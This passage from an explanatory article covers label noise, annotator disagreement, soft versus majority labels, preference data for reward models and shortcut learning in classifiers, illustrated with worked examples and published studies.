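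This method also depends heavily on the model's estimate at a single input, and Patrini and colleagues found that estimating the matrix was the main obstacle to near-perfect robustness. *Estimation of the Label-Noise Transition Matrix with Performance Guarantees via Selective Classification* (De Juan, Mazuelas and colleagues, 2026) uses a group of inputs instead of one. For each label, the method looks for a group of at least a chosen size in which that label is as common as possible, and counts all the labels in it. If 3 per cent of the comments selected as abusive were really acceptable, the estimate in the example would be 39.1 per cent instead of 40. A smaller group can be purer but gives a less precise estimate. De Juan and colleagues prove what they believe are the first error bounds for estimating the matrix from a finite sample. They assume that errors depend only on the category,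 and their bounds include a bias that remains when no sufficiently pure group exists.

A sample of correct labels makes most of this unnecessary. If the newspaper had 200 comments it knew were abusive, it could count how many its annotators had labelled "acceptable" and estimate the 60 per cent rate with a standard error of about 3.5 points. Input-dependent errors are harder to measure because each input can have its own matrix. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that these matrices cannot be recovered in general. The newspaper would need enough correct labels for every kind of comment its annotators might mislabel, including kinds it has not thought of.

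### Mistakes that annotators share

In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) divide labelling errors into three parts: item difficulty, the annotator's stable tendencies, and passing circumstances such as tiredness. They fitted an extended version of this model to a dataset in which several annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence for all three.

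A majority vote reduces errors that annotators make independently and less than half of the time. If each of three annotators has a 20 per cent chance of mislabelling a comment, the majority is wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. But if a misleading comment gives annotators a shared misconception, and each has a 60 per cent chance of error, adding more annotators makes a wrong majority more likely. With three annotators, the majority is wrong 64.8 per cent of the time, and with nine, about 73 per cent.

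The best-known measured case involves dialect. As *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) recounts, Sap and colleagues reported in 2019 that several widely used hate-speech datasets linked surface features of African American English with toxicity. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in that dialect offensive. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber trained classifiers on five sets of labelled tweets and found racial bias in all five (*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, 2019).

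When a classifier flags one group of tweets more often than another, the cause may be wrong labels, a difference in the tweets' content, or both. Evidence about the annotators makes it less likely that content explains the entire difference. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites a 2022 finding that annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Careful annotators can also disagree about what counts as toxic, but the builders of these datasets did not intend the labels to depend on the writer's dialect.

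More recent systems show similar gaps. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that a widely used toxicity model gave text in African American English scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in Standard American English. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, studied reward models, which learn from people's preferences to score a chatbot's possible answers. They compared paired texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English to reduce the effect of differences in content. The reward models matched human preferences 4 per cent less often on the African American Language texts and frequently gave them lower scores. Neither study isolates the labels as the cause, because a model can also learn an association with dialect from the text it is trained on before it sees any labels.

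### Keyword rules

A labelling rule repeats its mistakes because it treats every matching example the same way. *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (Chibane, George and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that labels a film review positive if it contains the word "pleasant". The rule mislabels every review that calls a film "far from pleasant".

Builders usually combine many such rules and let some of them leave examples unlabelled. Chibane and colleagues compared the labels from such combinations with the correct labels in 19 datasets. The share of wrong labels was 3 per cent for a set of text messages, 26 per cent for film reviews and 50 per cent for a five-category set in Hausa. The researchers expect errors to be most common where few rules apply or where the rules contradict one another. An overall error rate of 26 per cent would be harmless in a large dataset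 if the errors were random, but with labelling rules it can include whole groups of reviews in which most labels are wrong.

### Language models as annotators

A language model makes both random and systematic errors. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) attributes some random errors to sampling, the element of chance in how a model picks its words. Its examples of systematic errors include consistently giving higher scores than people do and misclassifying particular topics. Asking the same model several times averages out the errors from sampling but not the systematic ones.

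Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (2025) compared labels from several models and prompts with manual labels of YouTube replies. All of them agreed on about 20 per cent of the replies, which were easy. On the rest, the models agreed more with one another than with the manual labels. This suggests that the models share a bias, although the manual labels could also contain errors that the models avoid. Choosing the model and prompt with the best F1 score, a common measure of how well predicted labels match reference labels, did not reduce the bias.

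Models also have biases. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that even leading models disagree widely and warns that replacing one with another can change the conclusions of a statistical analysis. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) reviews evidence that models labelling abuse and media bias show biases that point the same way across datasets and prompts, and political leanings that differ between models. A vote among several models can therefore remove some of these biases, but not those that most of the models share.

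### How much patterned noise a classifier tolerated

Khan and Misri's message classifier lost more accuracy when wrong labels were easily confused with the right ones than when they were random. For each label, Khan and Misri found the wrong label that models trained on the original labels gave the highest average probability. They then replaced about a fifth of the training labels with these confusable ones. Mislabelled questions about logging in, for instance, all received the label for password questions, whereas random errors spread them across the other topics.

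Khan and Misri estimate that about 455 examples with their original labels would have done as well as all 2,818 with these errors. Matching the full set with random errors would have taken about 1,100. A simpler classifier, which counts words and short strings of characters, lost 10.1 points of accuracy when a fifth of the labels were replaced by their partners and 35.1 points when two-fifths were. It lost 19.5 points when two-fifths of the labels had random errors.

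This is class-conditional noise. Even at the higher rate, about 60 per cent of the labels for each option were unchanged, so a flexible classifier should have recovered with enough data. Its losses probably come from the small training set. The experiment does not show what happens when wrong labels outnumber correct ones for some kinds of message. It may also overstate the harm, because Khan and Misri chose the partners by looking at the models' answers on the test messages. Finally, it does not separate the effect of concentrating the errors on one option from the effect of choosing one that is easily confused with the correct option.

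To judge how much error such data might contain, Khan and Misri had a language model from another family label the 1,065 test messages. It disagreed with 3.5 per cent of the existing labels. On questions with named options, the model chose the partner in 16 of its 33 disagreements, compared with about 9 expected by chance. The 16 fell to 11 when Khan and Misri chose the partners without using any of the disputed messages. By interpolation, they estimate that errors at this rate would lower performance by about 1.3 points if the errors followed the partners and 0.1 points if the errors were random.

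The 3.5 per cent measures disagreement, so it leaves out any mistake that both models make. The original labels had already passed a check in which the model that wrote each message answered it again without seeing the intended label. That check removes inconsistent answers, but a misunderstanding the model repeats would pass and enter both the training and test labels.

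## Ambiguous examples on which annotators disagree

A transition matrix describes how often annotators miss the correct category, so using one assumes that every comment has a correct category, and "You muppet" may not. Suppose ten careful annotators read it, know who wrote it to whom, and still split six to four in favour of "abusive". Most datasets store one label per input, usually the majority's, so the comment enters the training data with the same label as a death threat that all ten annotators labelled abusive.

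### A split vote becomes a certain label

Most classifiers give each category a probability, and training usually minimises the cross-entropy between those probabilities and a target. If the target gives category *c* the probability *p*<sub>c</sub> and the classifier gives it *q*<sub>c</sub>, then

cross-entropy = −Σ *p*<sub>c</sub> ln *q*<sub>c</sub>

A single label, or hard label, gives one category a probability of 1. A soft label gives each category its share of the annotators' votes, here 0.6 for abusive and 0.4 for not abusive. If *q* is the classifier's probability that "you muppet" is abusive, the loss is −ln *q* with the hard label and −0.6 ln *q* − 0.4 ln(1 − *q*) with the soft label.

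| Predicted probability of "abusive" | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.6 | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.984 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.848 |

The hard-label loss keeps falling until *q* reaches 1. The slope of the soft-label loss is −0.6/*q* + 0.4/(1 − *q*), which is zero only at *q* = 0.6, so any more confident prediction gives a higher loss.

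Majority voting does more of the damage than hard labels do. Suppose a large crowd would split 60 to 40 in favour of "abusive" on each of 1,000 similar comments. If the newspaper buys one vote per comment, about 600 will be labelled "abusive" and 400 "acceptable", and the best single prediction for the group is still 0.6. If it buys five votes per comment and stores only the majority, about 683 will be labelled "abusive". With 101 votes per comment, the number rises to about 980, so buying more votes makes the stored labels a worse record of the split.

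### A scan that 30 per cent of experts call a tumour

This does little harm to a filter that only has to pick the more likely category, because 0.6 and 1 are both above 0.5. It matters more when one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

Suppose that missing a tumour costs a hospital ten times as much as a false alarm. If a scan shows a tumour with probability *p*, the expected cost is 10*p* for sending the patient home and 1 − *p* for flagging the scan. Flagging has the lower expected cost when 10*p* > 1 − *p*, or when *p* is above 1/11 (about 9 per cent). Kang and Mussmann (2026), in *Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation*, credit Elkan (2001) with the general method for deriving such thresholds from probabilities and costs.

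Suppose that missing a tumour counts as a loss of 10, a false alarm counts as a loss of 1, and 30 per cent of experts call a scan a tumour. If that share is taken as the probability of a tumour, sending the patient home has an expected loss of 3 and flagging the scan has an expected loss of 0.7, so the hospital should flag it. But the majority label is "healthy", so a flexible classifier trained on majority labels learns to give this scan a probability close to zero, as it does for a scan that no expert would call a tumour. Lowering the threshold for flagging to 1/11 afterwards doesn't help if both probabilities are below it.

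The example assumes that vote shares approximate probabilities. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues make this assumption explicitly for photographs in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019). If people's votes reflect how likely each category is for a given image, they argue, the vote shares estimate those probabilities better than the winning label alone. For scans, a hospital can check the assumption against biopsies. Tumours might turn up in 60 per cent of the scans that split experts 30 to 70, or in only 5 per cent, in which case "healthy" was the less harmful answer after all. No comparable test can establish whether a comment is abusive. But if the newspaper wants to know what share of its readers would find a comment abusive, the vote share estimates that directly, provided that the annotators resemble the readers.

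### Training on the votes

Peterson and colleagues tested soft labels on the 10,000 photographs in the CIFAR-10 test set. They collected 511,400 judgements from 2,571 people, about 51 for each photograph, and called the result CIFAR-10H. They excluded the 14 people who scored below 75 per cent on obvious pictures used as attention checks. They then trained eight network designs on 9,000 of the photographs at a time, once with the original hard labels and once with the share of votes each category received.

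Soft labels raised average accuracy from 83.5 to 84.5 per cent on the 50,000 photographs of the standard CIFAR10 training set, which served as test data. They raised it from 49.4 to 51.4 per cent on a set of less similar pictures, in which gazelles counted as deer and zebras as horses. Confidence changed more than accuracy did. Cross-entropy against the correct labels fell by 29 per cent on the first set and 38 per cent on the second, and the networks were much less confident when they were wrong. The paper also reports some resistance to adversarial examples, but a stronger attack reduced accuracy to 1 per cent.

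Photographs of animals and vehicles cause little disagreement, and most of the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H came from about 30 per cent of the images. Language gives annotators more to disagree about. Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, studied a task in which annotators read a short text and decide whether a statement about it is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. They collected 100 votes on each of 4,645 examples and named the dataset ChaosNLI. About two-thirds of these were examples from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, that only three of the five original annotators had labelled the same way.

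When 100 new annotators labelled each example, the majority label changed for 25 per cent of the SNLI examples and 32 per cent of the MNLI examples. One text describes a woman sitting on a bench with headphones on. Three of the five original annotators accepted that she was listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". Other examples remained divided, such as one where the new annotators split 50 to 50 on whether a person gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety". Five votes are too few to distinguish examples on which most people agree from those on which they are divided.

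The language models of the time were almost always right on ChaosNLI examples where annotators mostly agreed, and barely better than guessing on those with low agreement. The poor results on low-agreement examples are little evidence of a weakness in the models, because when people split evenly, the majority label is close to random and no classifier can predict it reliably.

Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, compared majority labels with soft labels on three datasets: ChaosNLI, texts that people rated for politeness (POPQUORN), and 1,103 images from CIFAR-10H ranging from consensus to strong disagreement. They trained a small network on top of a text or image model, which they left unchanged, and repeated each comparison from ten random starting points. Besides accuracy, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the cross-entropy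 minus its lowest possible value. For "you muppet", a prediction of 0.9 has a divergence of 0.984 − 0.673, or 0.311, and a prediction of 0.6 has a divergence of zero.

| Dataset | Votes per example | Accuracy, majority labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Divergence, majority labels | Divergence, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 51.75% | 55.30% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 52.00% | 51.98% | 0.430 | 0.361 |
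| CIFAR-10H subset | 50 | 78.51% | 78.14% | 0.596 | 0.406 |

Accuracy rose only on ChaosNLI. On the other two datasets, the differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The predictions moved closer to the annotators' votes on all three datasets, but by less than the paper claims. It reports an average reduction in divergence of 32 per cent, but its own figures give reductions of 13, 16 and 32 per cent, an average of about 20. Soft labels also made the classifier's uncertainty follow the annotators' more closely. On ChaosNLI, the correlation between the two rose from 0.13 to 0.28, which is still weak.

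Accuracy hides most of this benefit because it depends only on the top category. It also counts an error on a comment that split annotators 6 to 4 as heavily as one on a comment they judged 10 to 0. Kang and Mussmann instead weight each error by the absolute value of ln((yes votes + 1)/(no votes + 1)), which is 0.34 for a 6–4 vote and 2.40 for a 10–0 vote. On 1.8 million online comments that people had labelled for toxicity, a simple word-based classifier got 5.3 per cent of comments wrong, but these errors made up only 1.8 per cent of the total weight of all the comments. Most of its mistakes were on comments that had divided the annotators.

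When Kang and Mussmann used the same costs to weight training examples, the benefits were inconsistent. The vote margin is also a poor substitute for the real cost of an error when one kind of error is more serious than the other. If three out of ten annotators vote that a scan shows a tumour, using the margin would count flagging the scan as a mistake and sending the patient home as correct.

### When there are only a few votes

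CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI have 50 to 100 votes per example, but most projects can afford only a few. A vote share of 30 per cent has a standard error of about 5 percentage points with 100 votes and 20 points with five. If 30 per cent of all experts would say a scan shows a tumour, there is a 17 per cent chance that none of five randomly chosen experts would say so, and the soft label for "tumour" would then be zero.

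This is a weakness, but majority voting has a worse one. A majority of those five experts would call the same scan healthy 84 per cent of the time. Across many such scans, soft labels are right on average, whereas majority labels are biased towards the more common answer. A classifier that learns from similar scans together can average out the random errors in soft labels but not the bias in majority labels.

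Smoothing avoids shares of exactly zero or one. Kang and Mussmann's formula adds an imaginary vote to each side, so zero tumour votes out of five becomes a share of 1/7. That is above the hospital's threshold of 1/11, so it would flag even a scan that every expert called healthy, unless at least nine experts had voted. Since most patients don't have tumours, the hospital would do better to add votes in proportion to how common tumours are, rather than equally to both sides.

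Another option is to train on one vote at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, trained networks on CIFAR-10H with one randomly drawn vote per image and drew a new one for each pass through the data. In the comment example, the label is "abusive" on 60 per cent of passes and "acceptable" on 40 per cent. The average loss is therefore 0.6 × (−ln *q*) + 0.4 × (−ln(1 − *q*)), which is the soft-label loss. However, the random draws make training noisier on images with split votes, though not on those with unanimous votes.

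With all the votes available, the two methods performed about equally. Cross-entropy against the annotators' votes on new images was 0.505 with random draws, 0.510 with soft labels and 0.728 with majority labels. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh limited each image to a simulated sample of votes, random draws did better:

| Votes per image | Soft labels | One random vote per pass |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.586 | 0.560 |
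| 10 | 0.579 | 0.549 |
| 25 | 0.539 | 0.517 |
| 50 | 0.563 | 0.529 |

Two variants that cycled through the votes in a fixed order also beat soft labels at every sample size. The gains were largest for images whose sampled votes differed most from the full set, so the extra noise may stop the network from fitting an unrepresentative sample too closely. All twelve comparisons favoured the separate votes, but each figure averages only five training runs, too few for any of them to have passed the paper's correction for multiple testing.

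Drawing a new label on each pass is important. When Gheibi and Ghazizadeh kept the same drawn label for 50 passes, cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.669. A fixed random vote is correct on average across similar images, but a network with enough capacity can memorise each image's vote. This limits the advantage of buying one vote for each of 1,000 comments.

### Is the minority vote a mistake?

Training on vote shares makes sense only if the minority votes aren't all mistakes. Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, argues that this condition holds for many tasks, especially those that involve language. Researchers have traditionally assumed the opposite, and have taken the majority label, estimated which annotators are reliable, or discarded examples with low agreement. Plank calls plausible differences between annotators "human label variation" and reserves "error" for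 such things as slips of attention. She avoids "disagreement" because it suggests that the views cannot all hold. She adds that most papers proposing ways to learn from variation still test their models against single labels, which gives a model no credit for having learned it.

Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, treat some disagreement between annotators as error and some as legitimate. If annotators disagree about how many times a name appears in a document, somebody has miscounted, but when they disagree about whether a remark is sexist, they are drawing on different experiences and beliefs, and no label is simply correct. Image classification is in between, because some pictures are ambiguous. Kraus and Kroll also argue that votes are not all equally valid even in a subjective task, since some annotators will always be tired or confused.

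Forcing annotators to agree can also teach a classifier the wrong rule. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of researchers who wrote such strict rules for classifying television violence that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a crime drama. The annotators agreed on labels that few viewers would have accepted. A classifier trained on those labels would learn the researchers' written rules instead of the distinction those rules were meant to capture.

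*Position* (Xu, Santosh and Plank, 2025) goes further than either and argues that datasets should preserve variation for its own sake, because it reflects the diversity of human values. Measuring accuracy can't show whether this is right. The claim is plausible for questions such as what counts as abuse, but not for the scans, where an expert's vote is useful only as evidence about the patient.

Telling real disagreement from error usually requires information beyond the votes. Nie and colleagues used easy examples with known answers, which they chose by collecting 50 votes on each candidate and keeping those on which more than 95 per cent of annotators agreed. New annotators had to pass a test made from these examples, and about one in ten of their later questions also came from this set. Anyone who scored below 75 per cent on these later checks, or got four in a row wrong, had to stop.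 The remaining annotators averaged about 92 per cent on the easy examples, so mistakes could account for all seven votes that the woman with headphones was definitely listening to music, but not for the 50–50 split over the parachute.

If an annotator is asked the same question twice and changes their answer, the change probably reflects what Chew and colleagues count as passing circumstances rather than a settled difference of view. A consistent answer can still be unreasonable, because an annotator can misread the instructions the same way every time. Chew and colleagues also extend their model to allow each annotator their own correct answer, and they provide a test of whether a task fits that assumption better than a single shared truth.

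Kraus and Kroll recommend a pilot study in which dataset builders check whether clearer instructions would remove each disagreement. Xu and colleagues treat a label as an error if the annotator had no valid reason for it. Both approaches need people to examine individual cases, and Plank describes separating errors from useful variation as an open problem. Until it is solved, a cleaning tool that deletes surprising labels may also delete ambiguous examples.

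### Preferences between chatbot answers

Companies train chatbots partly on people's preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same request, a reward model learns from their choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^(−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>))), where *r*<sub>A</sub> and *r*<sub>B</sub> are their scores, so answers with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred.

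Xu and colleagues state that annotators disagree on over 30 per cent of the examples in two preference datasets, and that pure annotation error explains fewer than a quarter of these cases. The first figure comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used the individual votes behind MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of answers, with four annotators per pair) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators per pair). Annotators disagreed about the better answer in 39 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 24 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, so the rate is over 30 per cent for MultiPref and for the two datasets combined, but not for HelpSteer2 alone. The count leaves out pairs on which every annotator had at most a slight preference. In 11 per cent of MultiPref pairs and 15 per cent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who significantly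 preferred it.

The claim about annotation error has weaker support. Zhang and colleagues drew up a list of ten causes of disagreement and applied it to 50 new disagreements from each dataset. The length of the answers was a factor in 38 per cent of the MultiPref cases and 44 per cent of the HelpSteer2 cases, and an unclear request was a factor in 20 and 22 per cent. They concluded that factors of this kind influenced over 75 per cent of disagreements. But answers can differ in length without that difference causing the disagreement, and the list has no category for careless annotators. Its "errors" category covers faults in the chatbots' answers, which annotators may miss or weigh differently. The remaining disagreements therefore do not measure how often annotators made mistakes.

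The reward models that Zhang and colleagues tested did not detect disagreement among annotators. The researchers measured how often each model rated a pair of answers that had strongly divided annotators as more divisive than a pair on which they had agreed; guessing would score 50 per cent. On MultiPref, a Bradley–Terry model scored 46 per cent when trained on majority labels and 44 per cent when trained on every individual vote. Training on individual votes was not enough here, unlike in the image experiments. One likely reason is that the model gives each answer a single score, which cannot distinguish two answers that everyone finds equally good from two that each have strong supporters.

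Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict each answer's average score and how widely people's scores vary. This raised the detection score to 62 per cent without reducing how often the model picked the answer that annotators preferred. The improvement is modest, but the method could help builders find divisive requests that need a deliberate policy.

Tests of chatbots can have the same problem when another language model chooses the winner. On MultiPref, such a judge named a winner about as often when annotators disagreed (74 per cent of pairs) as when they agreed (73 per cent). Zhang and colleagues also used one of their reward models to pick the 50 most divisive requests in WildBench, a set of real user requests for testing chatbots. In 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse, and each time WildBench's judge preferred the answer that complied.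 A chatbot designed to refuse whenever some users would object to it complying would therefore lose points for those refusals.

### Whose votes make up the label

The share of annotators who choose a label depends on who the annotators are. Suppose 40 per cent of younger readers and 80 per cent of older readers find "you muppet" abusive, and the newspaper's readership is half young and half old, so the correct share is 60 per cent. If four-fifths of the annotators are young, the expected share is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 80, or 48 per cent. With enough annotators, the majority label would probably switch to "acceptable", and the soft label would be about 12 points too low. More votes from the same pool would not correct the error, because the share would settle near 48 per cent.

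If the newspaper has recorded each annotator's age group, it can give the two groups equal weight and recover the 60 per cent. Xu and colleagues recommend borrowing such methods from survey research, in which researchers define the population they want to describe and then recruit people to match it. They also ask dataset builders to publish individual votes, because a share of 60 per cent doesn't show whether annotators split by age or disagreed within every age group. Developers of language models rarely provide the information needed to check this. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis which found that developers of major models had almost stopped reporting annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022.

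Weighting can correct only for characteristics that the newspaper recorded, and the newspaper must still decide whose opinions should count. It might choose all its readers, the people who comment, or the people the insults target, and each choice could produce a different soft label for the same comment.

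## Examples that fit more than one rule

Even correct, undisputed labels can fit an unintended rule as well as the intended one, as they did when all the abusive comments came from threads about one football club. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) illustrate this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with photographs in which cows always stand on grass and camels always stand on sand. If a training set has 500 photographs of each animal, a rule based on the animal classifies all 1,000 correctly, and so does the rule "grass means cow, sand means camel". The two rules give different answers only for cows on sand and camels on grass, and the training set contains neither.

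More photographs from the same source would not help, because both rules would fit those too. The two rules therefore do equally well under empirical risk minimisation, and the network learns whichever one the training method tends to favour. That depends on such things as the network's design, its random starting point and the order in which it learns features.

### Fifty counterexamples

If 50 of the photographs are replaced with counterexamples, 25 of cows on sand and 25 of camels on grass, the background rule gets those 50 wrong, a training error of 5 per cent. The animal rule still has an error of zero, so empirical risk minimisation would pick it if these were the only two candidates.

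A third possibility is that a neural network uses the background and memorises the 50 exceptions, which also gives a training error of zero. On new photographs with the same mix, it would be right about 95 per cent of the time, but it would label nearly every new cow on sand a camel.

Early in training, the network can remove most of its loss by using only the background. If it gives each animal a probability of 50 per cent, its average cross-entropy is 0.693. If it uses only the background and gives the animal that usually appears with it 95 per cent, the average falls by 71 per cent, to 0.199. Most of the remaining loss comes from the 50 counterexamples. The network can reduce it by learning what a camel looks like or by memorising the 50 pictures. The outcome probably depends on which is easier, and adding counterexamples makes memorising harder without making camels harder to recognise.

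Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset of this kind called Waterbirds by placing photographed birds on new backgrounds. Most of its 4,795 training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. A standard image network classified every training picture correctly, including those 56. Its accuracy was 97.3 per cent on new pictures with the same mix, but 60.0 per cent on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

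A network that relied only on the background and memorised exceptions would have scored close to zero on that combination. This one had evidently learned something about birds, but it still went by the background in two pictures out of five. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped training early, the network got only 7.1 per cent of the training pictures in its worst group right, so it had apparently learned the background first. Early stopping guards against memorising label errors, but here it also kept the network from learning much from the counterexamples.

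Waterbirds is artificial, but annotators can also create a shortcut by accident. In MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, crowd workers used words such as "never" and "nobody" unusually often when they wrote contradictory sentences. Sagawa and colleagues trained a language model on this dataset, and it scored 82.5 per cent on average and 65.7 per cent on its worst group.

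### The preference for easy features

Simplicity bias is the tendency of training to settle on the simplest feature that fits the labels and neglect the others. Lee and colleagues demonstrated it with a task from earlier work by Shah and colleagues, in which each input is a handwritten digit joined to a photograph of a vehicle. The intended rule was to sort by vehicle, but in the training examples a zero always came with a car and a one always came with a truck, so either feature predicted the label. When the researchers then paired digits and vehicles at random, an ordinary network did no better than guessing, which is right 50 per cent of the time. A network that reads only the digit would also score 50 per cent, and zeros are much easier to tell from ones than cars are from trucks.

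The same tendency probably helps networks tolerate random label errors, but it is harmful when the simplest pattern is not the intended one. Features that are easy to learn can also be easy for an attacker to alter, so a shortcut can be a security weakness as well as a source of mistakes.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

When several rules fit the examples, simplicity bias doesn't always lead to the same one. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different rules that score about the same on held-back examples.

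One of their examples is an epidemic model rather than a neural network. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, where β is the transmission rate and *D* is the number of days a person stays infectious. A transmission rate of 0.3 per day with ten infectious days gives a growth rate of 0.2, and so does a rate of 0.7 with two infectious days. Both pairs fit the early case counts equally well. But in the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak with ten infectious days, and about 4.5 per cent with two. If a forecaster fits only the early counts, the predicted peak depends on which pair the fitting procedure happens to find.

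To look for the same effect in image classifiers, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in their random seed, the number that sets the random choices made during training. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies it averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, and a network's scores on the two sets were only weakly related. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings, pairs of networks disagreed on an average of 51 per cent of images, compared with 25 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object.

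Language models varied in a similar way. D'Amour and colleagues produced 100 versions of BERT, an early language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. All matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers then measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and repeated this for other professions. The correlation between these gender associations and the share of women in each profession ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Some versions relied on the stereotype much more than others, and no one could have identified them from the ordinary test score.

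D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which the shortcut improves the test score. For example, one skin-cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious lesions. The ink may reflect information that the photograph lacks, so the best-scoring rule for those photographs has to use it, and retraining with another seed won't remove that reliance. When a procedure is underspecified, a good rule scores as well as the shortcut, and the builders can choose it if they have another test on which the two rules score differently.

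### Hospitals, coins and tanks

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions to test whether networks trained in some hospitals also worked in others. Performance varied between hospitals, and the networks could identify which hospital an X-ray came from.

Recognising the hospital helps a network guess the diagnosis when pneumonia is more common at some hospitals than others. Suppose two hospitals supply equal numbers of X-rays, and 40 per cent of hospital A's patients have pneumonia but only 2 per cent of hospital B's. A rule that ignores the lungs and scores every X-ray from A above every X-ray from B would rank a random pneumonia case above a random healthy one 79 per cent of the time, counting ties as half. Within either hospital the figure would be 50 per cent,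 the same as guessing. Lee and colleagues cite a related problem with collapsed lungs. Many of the training X-rays show the drain that doctors insert as treatment, and a classifier that relies on the drain does worse on patients who have not yet been treated.

A system that learns from rewards can also pick up a shortcut. In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level.

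*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way on 100,000 levels got the displaced coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for an agent that only made random moves to the right. The small difference may come from avoiding monsters and lava rather than from pursuing the coin. The 2021 agent, however, collected the coin somewhat more often than an agent that ignored it completely would have.

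In the 2021 experiments, the agent missed the coin less often when a larger share of the training levels placed it at random instead of by the right-hand wall. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The counterexamples did not have to cover every position, at least in this simple game.

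The most popular story about shortcuts has no confirmed source. In the usual version, the US Army trained a network to spot tanks in photographs, and the network learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects contradictory versions going back to 1992. In some, the network had to tell American tanks from Soviet ones, and in others it had to find tanks in a forest. The versions also differ on whether it relied on the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed. *Detecting Tanks* quotes the 1992 version, which already calls the story a "legend". The story probably began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s.

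### Shortcuts in large pretrained models

Shortcuts were still a problem in mid-2025, even for models that had seen a large share of the pictures on the internet, including cows on sand. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) began with questions about real images that GPT-4o, then a leading model, had answered wrongly, and kept those where a shortcut appeared to be the cause. The test covers 124 types of shortcut, each with one realistic question and ten synthetic ones. The best of 15 models answered 37.1 per cent correctly.

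That figure overstates how often such models go wrong, because the questions were developed from a leading model's mistakes, but it suggests that different models share many of the same shortcuts. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples that emphasised the shortcuts raised accuracy to 78.40 per cent, and the improvement appeared to carry over to situations the training had not covered.

More recently, *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models that take in both pictures and text still often rely on the background to identify an object. Its tests include the Waterbirds dataset and Qwen3.5-9B, a model that came out after mid-2025. The three models it tested that can answer questions about pictures have 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the largest commercial systems. Language models can fail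 in a related way with text, by drawing too broad a lesson from a narrow set of correct examples.

### Training for the worst-served group

If the builders know which shortcut to expect, they can divide the training examples into groups by label and shortcut feature. Suppose the best available animal rule misreads 8 per cent of animals on either background, perhaps because some are far away:

| Group | Photographs | Errors of the background rule | Errors of the animal rule |
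|---|---|---|---|
| Cows on grass | 475 | 0% | 8% |
| Camels on sand | 475 | 0% | 8% |
| Cows on sand | 25 | 100% | 8% |
| Camels on grass | 25 | 100% | 8% |
| All photographs | 1,000 | 5% | 8% |

Empirical risk minimisation now prefers the background rule even though the training set contains counterexamples. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, compares rules by their worst group instead:

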